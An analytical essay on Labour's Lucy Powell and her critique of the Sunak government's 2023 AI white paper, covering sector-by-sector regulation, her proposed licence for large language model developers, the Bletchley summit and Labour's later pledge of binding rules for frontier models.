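# Lucy Powell's critique of the Sunak government's 2023 AI white paper

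## What the March 2023 white paper proposed and how ministers defended it

Lucy Powell, a British Labour politician, was her party's spokesperson on digital policy when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its plan for regulating AI in March 2023. She criticised the plan as slow, full of gaps and soon out of date. Britain has not yet settled the dispute. In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that the country still has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

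The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was a white paper, a document in which a British government sets out policy proposals, often for consultation. Ministers proposed that existing regulators should oversee AI, each in its own field, under shared principles that would at first have no legal force. They did not plan to create a new regulator or, at first, to introduce a new law.

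### Powell's post and the new department

In Britain, a shadow secretary of state is the opposition's spokesperson opposite a particular cabinet minister. Powell, the MP for Manchester Central, had shadowed the secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport since November 2021, according to Simpson (2023), in *Labour reshuffle*. Her brief included AI regulation. UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) records that Nadine Dorries, then head of the department (DCMS), issued the white paper's forerunner in July 2022.

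In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with Michelle Donelan as secretary of state. Tech Monitor reported that it combined parts of DCMS and the business department and took on the promotion of AI. *Starmer picks Peter Kyle as shadow science secretary* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that the post shadowing Donelan stayed empty until 4 September 2023, when Keir Starmer gave it to Kyle and made Powell shadow leader of the House of Commons. Until then, Chi Onwurah remained shadow science minister, a more junior post, and Powell kept the digital part of her old title. Labour therefore had no separate DSIT spokesperson in the shadow cabinet throughout the white paper's consultation, and Powell questioned the science secretary on AI.

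Powell has since become Labour's deputy leader and, in July 2026, education secretary. Downing Street merged DSIT with the business department in the same reshuffle, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

### How the framework was to work

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) started from the view that existing British law already covered much of AI, but in a piecemeal way. The Equality Act can apply to a discriminatory decision whether a person or a program makes it. Data protection law requires firms to process personal data fairly, and product safety law may cover goods that contain AI. DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) identified at least 18 legal frameworks that affect AI indirectly, and no regulator with sole responsibility for it. Businesses had told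 the government that they struggled to work out which rules applied to them.

DSIT also thought two features of AI made it harder to regulate than ordinary software. AI systems learn patterns from data, often ones people cannot easily see, and some act without continuing human control. This makes it difficult to explain an outcome and to decide who should be responsible for it. The white paper defined AI by these features, "adaptivity" and "autonomy", rather than by a list of technologies that might soon need revising.

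The remedy was sector-by-sector regulation, in which each existing regulator governs the uses of AI that fall within its own field. To keep the regulators consistent, the government would issue all of them with the same five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks.
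- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions in a degree of detail that suits the risk.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
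- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

DSIT illustrated the method with an imaginary recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist candidates. The equality and data protection regulators and the inspectorate for employment agencies would produce joint guidance on applying the principles to hiring, including what the company should disclose, how it should vet its suppliers, how it might detect bias, and how a rejected candidate could object. The company would have good reason to follow the guidance, but no AI statute would apply to it, and its binding obligations would still come from the Equality Act and data protection law.

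The principles were non-statutory, so the government would ask regulators to apply them but no law would require them to. DSIT acknowledged that the framework would at first create no new rights or routes to redress. A person who wanted to contest an AI decision would have to use whatever complaints procedure already existed.

Some regulators had warned the government that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. DSIT expected to introduce a duty requiring regulators to have due regard to them, after a period of voluntary use and "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would have placed no new legal obligation on companies. A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action. The government would drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles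 effectively without it.

DSIT "anticipated" the duty in the white paper, but ministers were less firm elsewhere. In *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, a letter of the same day to the chair of the Commons science committee, Donelan (2023) anticipated only that one "may be required". In the UK government's launch press release, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, ministers said still more loosely that legislation "could be introduced".

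DSIT planned a set of central functions to monitor and support the framework, initially run from inside government. Officials would evaluate how well it was working, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, scan for new developments and keep a register of AI risks across the economy. The register would also cover unlikely but very grave risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Officials would advise businesses and the public, keep British rules compatible with foreign ones, and support a "sandbox" in which regulators would help firms bring new AI products to market. DSIT left open whether an independent body might take over these functions later. It refused to create a cross-sector AI regulator, arguing that one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators.

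### The timetable

The consultation ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023. Within six months of publication, by the end of September 2023, DSIT was to respond to the consultation, issue the principles with some initial guidance for regulators, and publish a roadmap for the central functions. The response came more than four months late, on the date of Donelan's statement in *Tuesday 6th February 2024* (2024). Regulators were to act in the following six months, to March 2024. Ministers said in the UK government's press release that regulators would issue practical guidance over the 12 months after publication, but the white paper committed the government only to "encourage key regulators" to do so. Without a statutory duty, the government could hardly promise more.

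Everything else would come a year or more after publication: a first version of all the central functions, a draft risk register for consultation, and the first evaluation report. That report would include an assessment of whether the framework needed any statutory intervention, so the government's first planned verdict on whether to legislate would come in spring 2024 at the earliest.

### Foundation models

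A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies can build many applications. Large language models (LLMs), such as the models behind ChatGPT, are foundation models that learn from very large amounts of text. DSIT knew that these models fit awkwardly into a system that sorts AI by its uses. It wrote in section 3.3.3 of its white paper that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even how much they can do. A few organisations supply the models and many businesses build on them, so a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that relies on it. Because LLMs have so many uses, the department thought they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit.

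DSIT still chose to wait, writing that "at this point it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" because doing so would risk stifling innovation, preventing adoption and distorting the country's AI ecosystem. It also argued that making developers of foundation models legally responsible for too much of what other companies did with them would hamper innovation, and that the question of liability was changing too quickly for ministers to settle yet.

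While it waited, the government planned some steps on large language models (LLMs). Regulators could issue guidance to LLM developers, for instance on what to disclose about training data, and the central functions were to make LLMs a "core focus". A new Foundation Model Taskforce would build up British capability, more through investment than through rules. DSIT also floated a stricter measure, under which government could track the computing power developers use to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. The consultation asked whether respondents thought compute was a useful tool. DSIT added that the measure might become less useful if open-source development spread.

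Ministers had therefore considered LLMs, but DSIT described a gap that its own regulators could not easily fill, then justified leaving it open by citing the downsides of acting. That position is defensible if central monitoring detects problems early and Parliament then acts quickly, but the full set of central functions was at least a year away.

### The ministers' case

Ministers' main argument was that risk depends on use. Donelan's foreword to the white paper contrasted a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice. The model might be identical, but the possible harm is much greater in the second case. The white paper also argued against labelling whole sectors as dangerous, because an AI tool that looks for superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk even in critical infrastructure. If Parliament wrote one rule for the technology or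 the sector, it would probably be too strict for harmless uses or too lenient for serious ones.

If regulation should depend on how AI is used, the people best placed to judge are those who already know the uses. The medicines regulator, for example, had already published a roadmap for AI in medical devices in 2022. Regulators had also told DSIT that a proper assessment should include the risk of *not* using AI, such as when a diagnostic tool never reaches a hospital. A sector regulator can weigh that loss against the danger of error, which a general AI body might find hard to do. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an article in Internet Policy Review, credits the sector-led approach with several novel and well-suited initiatives, but criticises central government's growing wish to promote innovation by weakening checks.

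Donelan also argued that "by rushing to legislate too early, we would risk placing undue burdens on businesses," and that these would fall hardest on small firms without compliance teams. Early legislation also becomes outdated. The department's impact assessment cited the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. British officials thought the draft was unsuited to such systems and by then very hard to change. This was a fair criticism of the 2021 draft, but the EU added rules for general-purpose models before it adopted the Act in 2024.

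Officials also estimated that the government's preferred option, which kept existing regulators and added a due-regard duty and central support, would cost a net £351 million or so over ten years. They put the cost of a central AI regulator enforcing requirements like the EU's at about £7.5 billion. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a study for the government, likewise found that changes to sectoral rules would reduce AI revenue less.

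I would not lean on the £7.5 billion.

The officials assumed, without measuring it, that an AI business would bear a tenth of the compliance cost under their preferred option. They put no money value on the harms that regulation might prevent, although they judged that a central regulator would bring consumers the greatest benefits. They conceded that nobody could estimate the impacts accurately at that stage. None of their options was a narrow rule for the few developers of the largest models.

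Finally, ministers argued that flexible rules could adapt as the technology changed. In a written statement to the Commons on publication day (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2023), Donelan said the framework would begin without statutory force so that government could test it, learn and "intervene further if necessary". She placed it between the more rigid regimes abroad and the position of those who saw no need to intervene at all. Ministers could fill any gaps with targeted laws. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the example of self-driving vehicles, since road safety law works by licensing human drivers and no regulator could fix that alone. In its impact assessment, DSIT admitted that there would be a delay between a new risk appearing and a law to deal with it. It judged the delay acceptable, partly because it considered the British Parliament fast by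 international standards.

The only bill that Donelan mentioned in her statement was the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was already before Parliament. It would have relaxed article 22 of the UK's data protection rules, which limits decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Ministers wanted to replace a general prohibition on such decisions with a right to specific safeguards.

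By June 2023 Chloe Smith had taken over as science secretary while Donelan was on maternity leave. On 14 June Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative former culture secretary, argued to her that the long struggle over the Online Safety Bill had taught Parliament to regulate swiftly, before it had to retrofit rules onto a mature technology (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). Smith replied by drawing "the distinction between regulation and legislation". The government meant to use established bodies that already regulate under existing Acts, so on this view it could put off a new law and still regulate AI.

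The distinction is real, and it works well where a regulator already has the power to act, as the data protection regulator does over unfair uses of personal data. It is much weaker where existing law does not cover the conduct. DSIT's officials had described such a case in the impact assessment, where a supplier might act against the fairness principle without breaking any law, and the regulator would have no power to stop it.

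## Powell's objections and the licence she proposed instead

Opening for Labour in the Budget debate on 20 March 2023, nine days before the white paper came out, Powell said Britain should be "the first to set the rules of the game" for technology. According to Hansard, she argued that early rules would attract companies that wanted certainty and let British values shape new technologies before China or another country did so. She thought ministers had already lost ground by regulating digital technology slowly. One of her examples was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. She said ministers had failed to foresee the security risk and then faced an expensive job of removing it from national infrastructure.

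Donelan had just recommended the reverse order for new technologies, with "a lighter touch to regulation in the first stages" and alignment with the rest of the world later. Each expected her own approach to attract investment, but Powell named no company that had chosen a country because it regulated early. Although she asked what had happened to promised laws on digital markets and broadcasting, she did not ask for one on AI.

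### The statement of 29 March

Powell raised four objections in her three-sentence response to the white paper, as quoted by Wingate (2023) in *Government sets out ‘adaptable’ approach to regulating fast-developing AI*.

Powell first objected that the rules would take "months, if not years, to come into effect", while ChatGPT, Google's Bard and other systems were already becoming part of everyday life. She was right about the timetable. Ministers expected regulators to take up to a year over their guidance, and had set no date for the duty to have due regard. Ministers could reply, as Chloe Smith did in June, that existing law already applied to AI. That would answer a claim that nobody was regulating AI, but it would not bring the new framework into effect any sooner. If people come to depend on a tool before anyone has set rules for it, regulators must later change products already in use.

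Powell also said the government risked "reinforcing gaps in our existing regulatory system". This is a stronger charge than saying it would leave gaps open, and she did not explain it. She probably meant that a plan built on existing regulators would help most in fields that already have a capable regulator, such as medicine, and least in fields that have none. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) accepted that some AI risks might fall outside every regulator's remit, and worried that a regulator might stretch its remit to fill a gap and add to the confusion. Powell and DSIT agreed that there were gaps, but disagreed about whether ministers could safely look for them first and legislate afterwards.

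She also complained that the system would become "hugely complex for businesses and citizens to navigate". DSIT thought it was already complex, and that shared principles would help. Its example was an imaginary insurer that uses AI to set premiums. The firm might have to follow data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, and it had delayed its product because it could not work out what to do. Joint guidance, as in the recruitment example, would help the insurer if the regulators wrote it and agreed with one another. But it would not reduce the number of laws or regulators, and a customer who suspected that the algorithm was discriminatory would still have to find the right regulator.

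Finally, Powell said ministers were "weakening those foundations" through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. I think this was her best point, although she gave it only a sentence. The white paper relied on existing statutes for its binding obligations, and the government was proposing to loosen data protection law, one of the most important of them.

### Automated decisions, bias and monitoring at work

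Powell made the fuller case against the Data Bill on 17 April 2023, in the first full Commons debate on it. She welcomed attempts to simplify the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain had kept after Brexit, because small firms found it hard to follow. But she told MPs that companies that had finally understood GDPR would now have to comply with a 300-page Bill as well. She also feared that the EU might stop accepting British data protection as adequate, which would make it harder for firms to move personal data between Britain and the EU.

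Powell's main concern about AI was that people would find it harder to challenge what companies did with their data. She said the Bill would weaken protections against automated decisions, make it easier for companies to refuse people's requests to see their own data, and end the requirement for data protection impact assessments. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour backbencher, made the detailed argument about bias, interrupting to say that machine learning spreads the biases in its data. She added that the Bill would let the secretary of state decide by regulation whether automated decisions needed any meaningful human involvement. Powell agreed with both points (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*).

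Powell then gave her own examples, saying that facial recognition trained mostly on white faces is more likely to misidentify a black face and that AI language bots reproduce the limits of their creators and their data. She asked who would be responsible when such systems harmed a whole group. Privacy law handles group harm poorly because it mostly gives rights to individuals, and a rejected applicant may have no way of knowing that a system has rejected many similar people.

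Powell said employers already used algorithms to allocate holidays, assign roles and rate performance. A low rating could lead to discipline or dismissal. Workers could not challenge a rating if they did not know an algorithm had produced it, so they needed the right to find out as well as the right to object.

The Conservative former minister who spoke next accepted that the law needed safeguards against bias. But because the technology was moving so fast, he thought ministers should be able to adjust the rules by secondary legislation, which Parliament passes more quickly than a full Act. This repeated the white paper's argument for flexibility, which is reasonable, but ministers could use such a power to remove protections as easily as to add them.

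Powell spoke about workers again in July, in a speech to technology leaders. She called the government's approach "confused, chaotic and slow", according to New Statesman's *Labour says government approach to AI leaves workers disadvantaged* (2023). Tech Monitor, which had an advance copy of the speech, reported her warning that workers could end up "on the wrong side of biased algorithms and robot firing". She said Labour would ensure that companies designed technology, including the systems they use for surveillance, hiring and dismissal, with worker safety in mind. It would also set up a body called Skills England to improve training.

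Powell wanted AI deployed with "fairness, accountability, safety by design, and a government acting strategically". Fairness, accountability and safety were already among the white paper's five principles, so she and ministers were fairly close on values. They differed more over how far government should go to enforce those principles.

### A licence to build large language models

Most of these objections concern what companies and employers do with AI, but in an interview with the Guardian on 5 June 2023, Powell discussed the models themselves. Fox News reported her as saying that her "real point of concern" was the lack of any regulation of LLMs, including "how they are built, how they are managed or how they are controlled". A regulator that looks only at the tools built on an LLM may never examine the model itself.

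Powell proposed requiring developers to hold a licence before they could build such models, and cited medicines and nuclear power as good examples. She preferred rules on development to bans on particular technologies, and said AI needed "an active, interventionist government approach". Hardman wrote in *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* that Powell had also suggested a public body, at arm's length from ministers, to run the system.

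Powell spoke tentatively about the licence, saying "That is the kind of model we should be thinking about," and Labour was still working on its AI policy at the time. Fox News nevertheless presented the licence as the party's position.

The licence would have gone well beyond anything in the white paper. Under the reporting duty that DSIT had suggested, the government would only have learned who was building large models, while a licensing body could also have refused developers permission.

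Powell's two examples, medicines and nuclear power, are regulated differently. Britain's medicines regulator approves a finished drug for particular conditions after the manufacturer has tested it on patients. The nuclear regulator licenses an operator to use a particular site before the operator builds a reactor there. Powell spoke of a licence to *build* models, which is closer to the nuclear system. The medicines system fits LLMs imperfectly because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no stated use. Approving a model for one use at a time would lead back towards the sector-by-sector regulation she was criticising.

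### One model under both systems

Donelan's contrast between a chatbot's summary and its medical advice helps compare the two approaches. Suppose an American company trains an LLM that sometimes invents a plausible answer when it lacks the right one.

If a British user asked the chatbot to summarise a newspaper article and it made up a figure, probably nobody would act under the sector-by-sector plan. The data protection regulator might look into it if the summary contained false claims about a named person. Consumer law might help a paying customer, although DSIT said it was not yet clear whether that law gave the right protection for AI-based services. Ministers would be content with this because the harm is small.

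A health company might build the same LLM into a program that assesses symptoms and recommends treatment. The sector plan is strongest in this case because the medicines regulator also oversees medical devices. It can demand evidence that the program is safe, and its staff know what a dangerous error looks like. Even so, DSIT gave automated triage as an example of unclear liability. A patient given bad advice might struggle to establish who was responsible and to obtain redress.

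The case is harder when a user skips the health company and types the same symptoms into the ordinary chatbot. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended purpose, so a developer that sells a general chatbot and tells people not to rely on it for medical advice may fall outside the medicines regulator's reach. DSIT had described a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity it has found online and the user gets hurt, and listed it among the risks that existing law might not sufficiently address. Under the white paper, officials would monitor such cases and advise ministers on whether to act.

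A licensing body could act earlier by testing the model for invented answers, including answers to medical questions, and refusing a licence until the developer had reduced them. One correction to the model would then improve the summary, the health company's program and the ordinary chatbot. Without such a body, each sector regulator would have to discover the same fault separately, and perhaps none would have the power to make the developer fix it.

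But the ministers' argument about use is a good one, because a licence on the model would also leave many risks unchecked. The health company might connect the LLM to the wrong patient records, remove its warnings, or let it decide who gets to see a doctor, and the licensing body would not find any of this by testing the model alone. The body would also struggle to choose a pass mark, because an error rate that is tolerable in a summary could be lethal in advice about doses.

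Another problem is that the developer is American. A British licence to build models would not, taken literally, apply to a model trained in California. Parliament would also have to require a licence to offer the model in Britain, and decide how to handle models that anyone can download.

A licence would work best on top of sector regulation. Powell seems to have intended it as an addition, since she complained that LLMs had no regulation at all.

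### Simpler rules, and more of them

Powell's complaints about complexity are in some tension with her proposals. In March she said the white paper would make the system too complicated, and in April she said the Data Bill was "not cutting red tape". Yet she also wanted to keep the data protections that the Bill would remove, address harms to whole groups, and license LLM developers.

Powell could have reconciled these aims by arguing that a demanding licence for the few developers of foundation models could spare everyone else from investigating the underlying model. This would work only if sector regulators accepted the licence as evidence. Otherwise, businesses would face a new layer of regulation on top of the existing rules. She does not seem to have made this argument, but it is probably the best defence of her position.

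Speed is a bigger problem for Powell's proposal. Her first objection to the white paper was that it would take too long, but a licensing system would need an Act of Parliament, a body with expert staff and an agreed way to test models. In her July speech she called the Online Safety Bill an example of "how not to do digital regulation", partly because of its delays. An AI licensing bill could easily have been delayed too, and her stronger system might well have taken longer than the weak guidance ministers were offering within about a year.

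The government could have asked regulators for guidance while it drafted a law. Waiting a year to decide whether to legislate was likely to delay any eventual law.

Powell had argued in March that companies would come to Britain for certainty. A licence can provide that if developers know in advance what they must do to get one, but unclear requirements give them a reason to build somewhere else.

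### What she left open

Powell did not give the details that would have determined whether her licence was a modest measure or a very heavy one, though an opposition politician does not have to set out full legislation in a newspaper interview. When she appeared on the BBC's *World at One* the day after the Guardian interview, Hardman thought she "didn't sound fully up-to-date herself".

Powell did not say which models would need a licence. The rule might apply to only a handful of large companies if Parliament set a high threshold, but it would also apply to university researchers and start-ups if it covered every LLM. She also did not say what would happen to models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT and Bard, which had prompted her complaint about delay.

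New Statesman reported that, after Peter Kyle took over the technology brief, Labour had still not decided whether the arm's-length body would be a new regulator or an existing one with more powers. An industry source told the magazine that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing. The source warned that it would need a "tiered approach" to avoid putting smaller businesses at a disadvantage.

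The licensing test is the hardest part of the proposal to specify. Powell said she was worried about bias, discrimination, surveillance and economic disruption on the scale of the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s. A licensing body could measure some kinds of bias before a developer released a model, but it could not tell from the model whether an employer would later use it to monitor or replace staff. The licence would therefore have done little about several of the harms she cared about most.

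Powell also did not say what penalty a developer would face for ignoring the rule. It could have been a fine, a ban on selling its model in Britain or a criminal prosecution, and a large company would treat each of those very differently.

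## Labour's attack as Sunak turned to frontier AI safety

While Powell was proposing her licence, Sunak was changing the way he talked about AI. In March his ministers had presented it mainly as an industry to encourage. By late May he was discussing existential threats with the heads of the companies that build the most advanced models. Labour argued that the prime minister's own alarm showed that his white paper was obsolete.

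### Sunak's change of emphasis

On 18 May 2023 Sunak promised "guardrails" for AI and said British regulation must evolve as the technology advanced, according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). The threats he had in mind included disinformation and lost jobs. BT had just said it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI. Sunak's call for regulation to evolve was as close as he came to Labour's charge that the rules were out of date, but it did not contradict the white paper, which ministers had designed to be adjusted.

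Six days later Sunak and Chloe Smith met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the joint statement, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", and voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. In March the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had treated existential risk as unlikely and as one entry on a planned risk register. The statement also cited the white paper as proof that Britain had deliberately chosen an "agile" approach.

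At the end of May, dozens of AI experts compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons. Sunak then flew to Washington for talks with President Biden, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government still took credit for one of the first national "blueprints" for responsible AI, presumably the white paper.

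Sunak set out his new approach at London Tech Week on 12 June. The three companies had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, and £100 million would go to an expert taskforce. He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He did not propose any regulation or mention the white paper.

The £100 million was not new either. It belonged to the Foundation Model Taskforce, and New Statesman (2023) pointed out the next day that ministers had described the money differently in April, as mainly for building "sovereign" British AI for public services. The magazine concluded that Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge the dangers but was still pursuing light regulation. That was accurate in June, since no company had a new legal obligation.

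### Powell on *The World at One*

Powell defended her proposed licence on BBC radio on 6 June, while Sunak was in Washington. The presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had not talked more about AI before if it was so worried, and whether Sunak was already doing what Powell wanted. Powell replied that he was "now quite late in the day coming to this", because he had published his own AI strategy only two months earlier.

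Powell's answer was weak, because Sunak had discussed existential threats with the AI companies 12 days before her licensing proposal appeared in the Guardian. Labour had attacked the white paper on the day it came out, but did not suggest a rule for large language models until June. Powell could have replied that Sunak was seeking voluntary measures and international talks, whereas she wanted a legal requirement in Britain. That would have answered Montague's second question better than arguing over who had started first.

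When Montague asked how the regulatory framework would work, Powell said "I don't have all the answers". She said she would quickly bring together a group to work with government on guardrails, and again mentioned nuclear power and medicines. She also said she had tried ChatGPT, but it would not write her jokes about the Conservative Party.

Hardman thought the interview showed a wider fault in Labour, which regularly attacked policies by saying "we would do this better" without analysing the problem or explaining why a Labour government would be more competent. She conceded that it was perhaps unfair to single out Powell, since most MPs seemed to know very little about AI.

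Hardman was right about the interview, because a promise to convene a group is not a policy and Powell had been calling for a licence without knowing how it would work. But the government also had a process rather than a policy for large language models. It planned to monitor them and decide later, while Powell had at least said what she wanted the law to do.

On 13 June, Keir Starmer told London Tech Week that "foundation AI needs regulation" and that Labour would probably want an "overarching regulatory framework", according to Morrison (2023), in *Keir Starmer wants to “speed up” pace of AI regulation*. Morrison thought Starmer was echoing Powell and that his plans could include licensing, but did not quote him promising a licence. Starmer therefore supported Powell on regulating the models, but licensing remained her suggestion.

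Starmer was less interested in extreme risks than Sunak was. Asked about a threat like the one in the *Terminator* films, he said he tended to be "much more grounded than that" (Hughes, 2023, *Starmer says UK needs to be prepared for 'rapid change' with AI*). He expected AI to affect jobs within 12 to 18 months and complained that Britain had only "piecemeal, sector-by-sector regulation". Downing Street defended the size of the industry, replying that Britain was second only to the United States among democracies leading on AI, but did not answer his point about regulation.

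### Whether the white paper was "defunct"

In the Commons on 14 June, Alex Davies-Jones, one of Labour's junior technology spokespeople, said the white paper was "already out of date" and asked what the government was doing to train workers. Smith replied that she had "not seen any substance to Labour's approach in this field". Davies-Jones had not offered an alternative in her question, but newspapers had reported Powell's proposal for a licence nine days earlier. The proposal was definite, though it lacked detail, as Hardman had complained.

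Later in the same session Powell asked Smith whether she agreed "with the Prime Minister that her AI White Paper is now defunct". Smith did not say whether Sunak considered it defunct. According to Parallel Parliament, she repeated the themes of his speech from two days earlier, that Britain would lead at home and overseas and change its public services, and added that the Opposition "could do an awful lot better".

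Sunak does not seem to have called the white paper defunct in public. He had said in May that regulation must evolve, but his government had praised the white paper after the meeting with the chief executives and again when it announced the summit. Powell may have been thinking of press briefings, since New Statesman reported that the government had begun telling journalists it would harden its approach. Even so, she presented her own inference as the prime minister's opinion. Smith had told MPs at the start of the session that the government would regulate AI through the white paper's flexible framework and five principles, so the policy was still in force.

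Powell also complained that the Data Bill "does not even mention AI". She had made a stronger case in April, when she argued that the Bill would weaken protections against automated decisions, which it could do without mentioning AI.

Labour expanded on the argument in a general debate on AI on 29 June. Davies-Jones said the white paper was out of date "just months after being published" and that its "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later". She objected that the paper placed no new duty on public bodies to be open about their use of AI, and that the consultations and roadmaps could take up to two years. She also asked whether ministers had assessed the merits of regulating foundation models immediately (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

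Paul Scully, a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the white paper "remains very much in date because of its flexibility". He said ministers had built it around outcomes so that regulators could manage unforeseen risks as well as known ones. He thought the summit should not "be viewed in isolation" from Britain's work on AI with the G7, the OECD and other international bodies. He did not address the question about foundation models.

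### A summit abroad and sector rules at home

Scully had a good case that the summit and the white paper could coexist. An employer's biased hiring software and a model that helps someone make a weapon are very different problems. The equality and data protection regulators can deal with the first, but no sector regulator is well placed to deal with the second. Because the leading developers work in several countries, it makes sense for governments to discuss that problem together. DSIT had also allowed for extreme risks in March, through its register and the taskforce. Sunak could become more worried about losing control of AI without abandoning guidance for recruiters.

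"Defunct" was therefore too strong. Labour's criticism works better against the white paper's argument that risk depends on how people use AI. The dangers Sunak had begun to emphasise depend heavily on what a model can do, and Powell had already complained that nobody regulated the models themselves. Sunak was moving towards her view of the problem, although he still rejected a new law.

### Labour's line after Powell

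Powell lost the digital brief when she became shadow leader of the House of Commons in September 2023, two months before the summit. BBC News (2023) called the move "a direct job swap" with Thangam Debbonaire, who took over culture. AI passed to Peter Kyle, the new shadow science secretary. Powell had been a contender for Kyle's post, according to Times Higher Education.

Powell wrote that she was sorry to leave her colleagues and counted "shaping agenda around tech & AI" among her team's achievements. Her new job would include preparing the next Labour government's first King's Speech, in which a government announces its planned laws (LabourList (2023)). She no longer spoke for Labour on AI, and Kyle gave the party's response to the summit.

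Labour's junior spokespeople continued to criticise the government at the party conference in October. Matt Rodda, the shadow minister for AI, said it had taken "a very long time" to write the white paper and consult on it. He also criticised the summit for "looking at one aspect of AI rather than the whole piece" and neglecting AI's economic potential. Davies-Jones said Sunak "sees himself as a tech bro" and wanted to be remembered as the man who protected the world from AI. UKTN's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI* reported her view that the summit had "lost its way" and should deal with jobs, data privacy, disinformation and bias.

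This was awkward for Labour, which had attacked the government in June for failing to regulate the most powerful models and by October was attacking a summit for concentrating on them. The two complaints are compatible if Labour wanted to regulate foundation models mainly because of their everyday harms, which is roughly how Powell had put it. Her worries included bias, surveillance and unemployment, none of which depended on AI escaping human control. Voters seemed to have similar priorities. In a survey by the think tank Labour Together, cited in New Statesman (2023), the public worried most about misinformation, job losses and the use of AI to monitor workers.

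Gill and Shepley (2023) made a milder version of the same criticism in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, written for the Institute for Government, another think tank. They accepted that the summit would focus on international risk, but thought ministers must also do much more to prepare Britain for AI.

### "Not to rush to regulate"

Sunak gave his fullest account of the dangers on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He had published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

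Sunak then described a problem that Powell might have used to justify her licence. He said that only the companies were testing their models for safety, that even they did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and that competition pushed them to move quickly. He argued that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because Britain should presume in favour of innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said he would set up an AI Safety Institute inside government to examine and test new models.

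The argument from ignorance is strong against detailed technical standards, which Parliament could easily have got wrong in 2023, but much weaker against a law that only requires companies to let the government test their models. Such a law would have helped produce the knowledge Sunak said he lacked, and the institute would not have had to depend on the companies' goodwill.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of AI. They agreed to support an international scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until then only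 developers had tested such models, and "that must change".

These were achievements, particularly the declaration, since some people had told Sunak he would never get China to agree to one. But the testing agreement was not binding. Unlike the licensing body Powell had proposed, the institute had no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop it from releasing one after a bad result.

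When a journalist asked whether a voluntary agreement was enough, Sunak said legislation took time and that governments first had to know exactly what they were legislating for. He added that, ultimately, "binding requirements will likely be necessary" and should rest on evidence from the institute's tests (LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023)). Although he gave no date, this went further than the white paper, in which ministers had said only that it was too early for specific rules on foundation models.

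### Kyle's pledge compared with the licence

Kyle responded the same day that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation" for the small group of companies developing the most powerful models. He said these models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. He called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave national security risks and then declined to act quickly. DSIT responded by citing the testing agreement, the new institute and the declaration, according to Lloyd (2023) in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*.

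Kyle's plan would require a company to report to the government before training a model above a certain capability threshold, and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) reported that the company would also have to keep its information secure, presumably so that nobody could steal a dangerous model.

Powell's licence would have required developers to get permission before they started, which was much stricter than Kyle's proposal that they only give notice. Kyle did not say what would happen if a model then failed its tests. Without a power to block the release, independent oversight might have produced little more than a worrying report.

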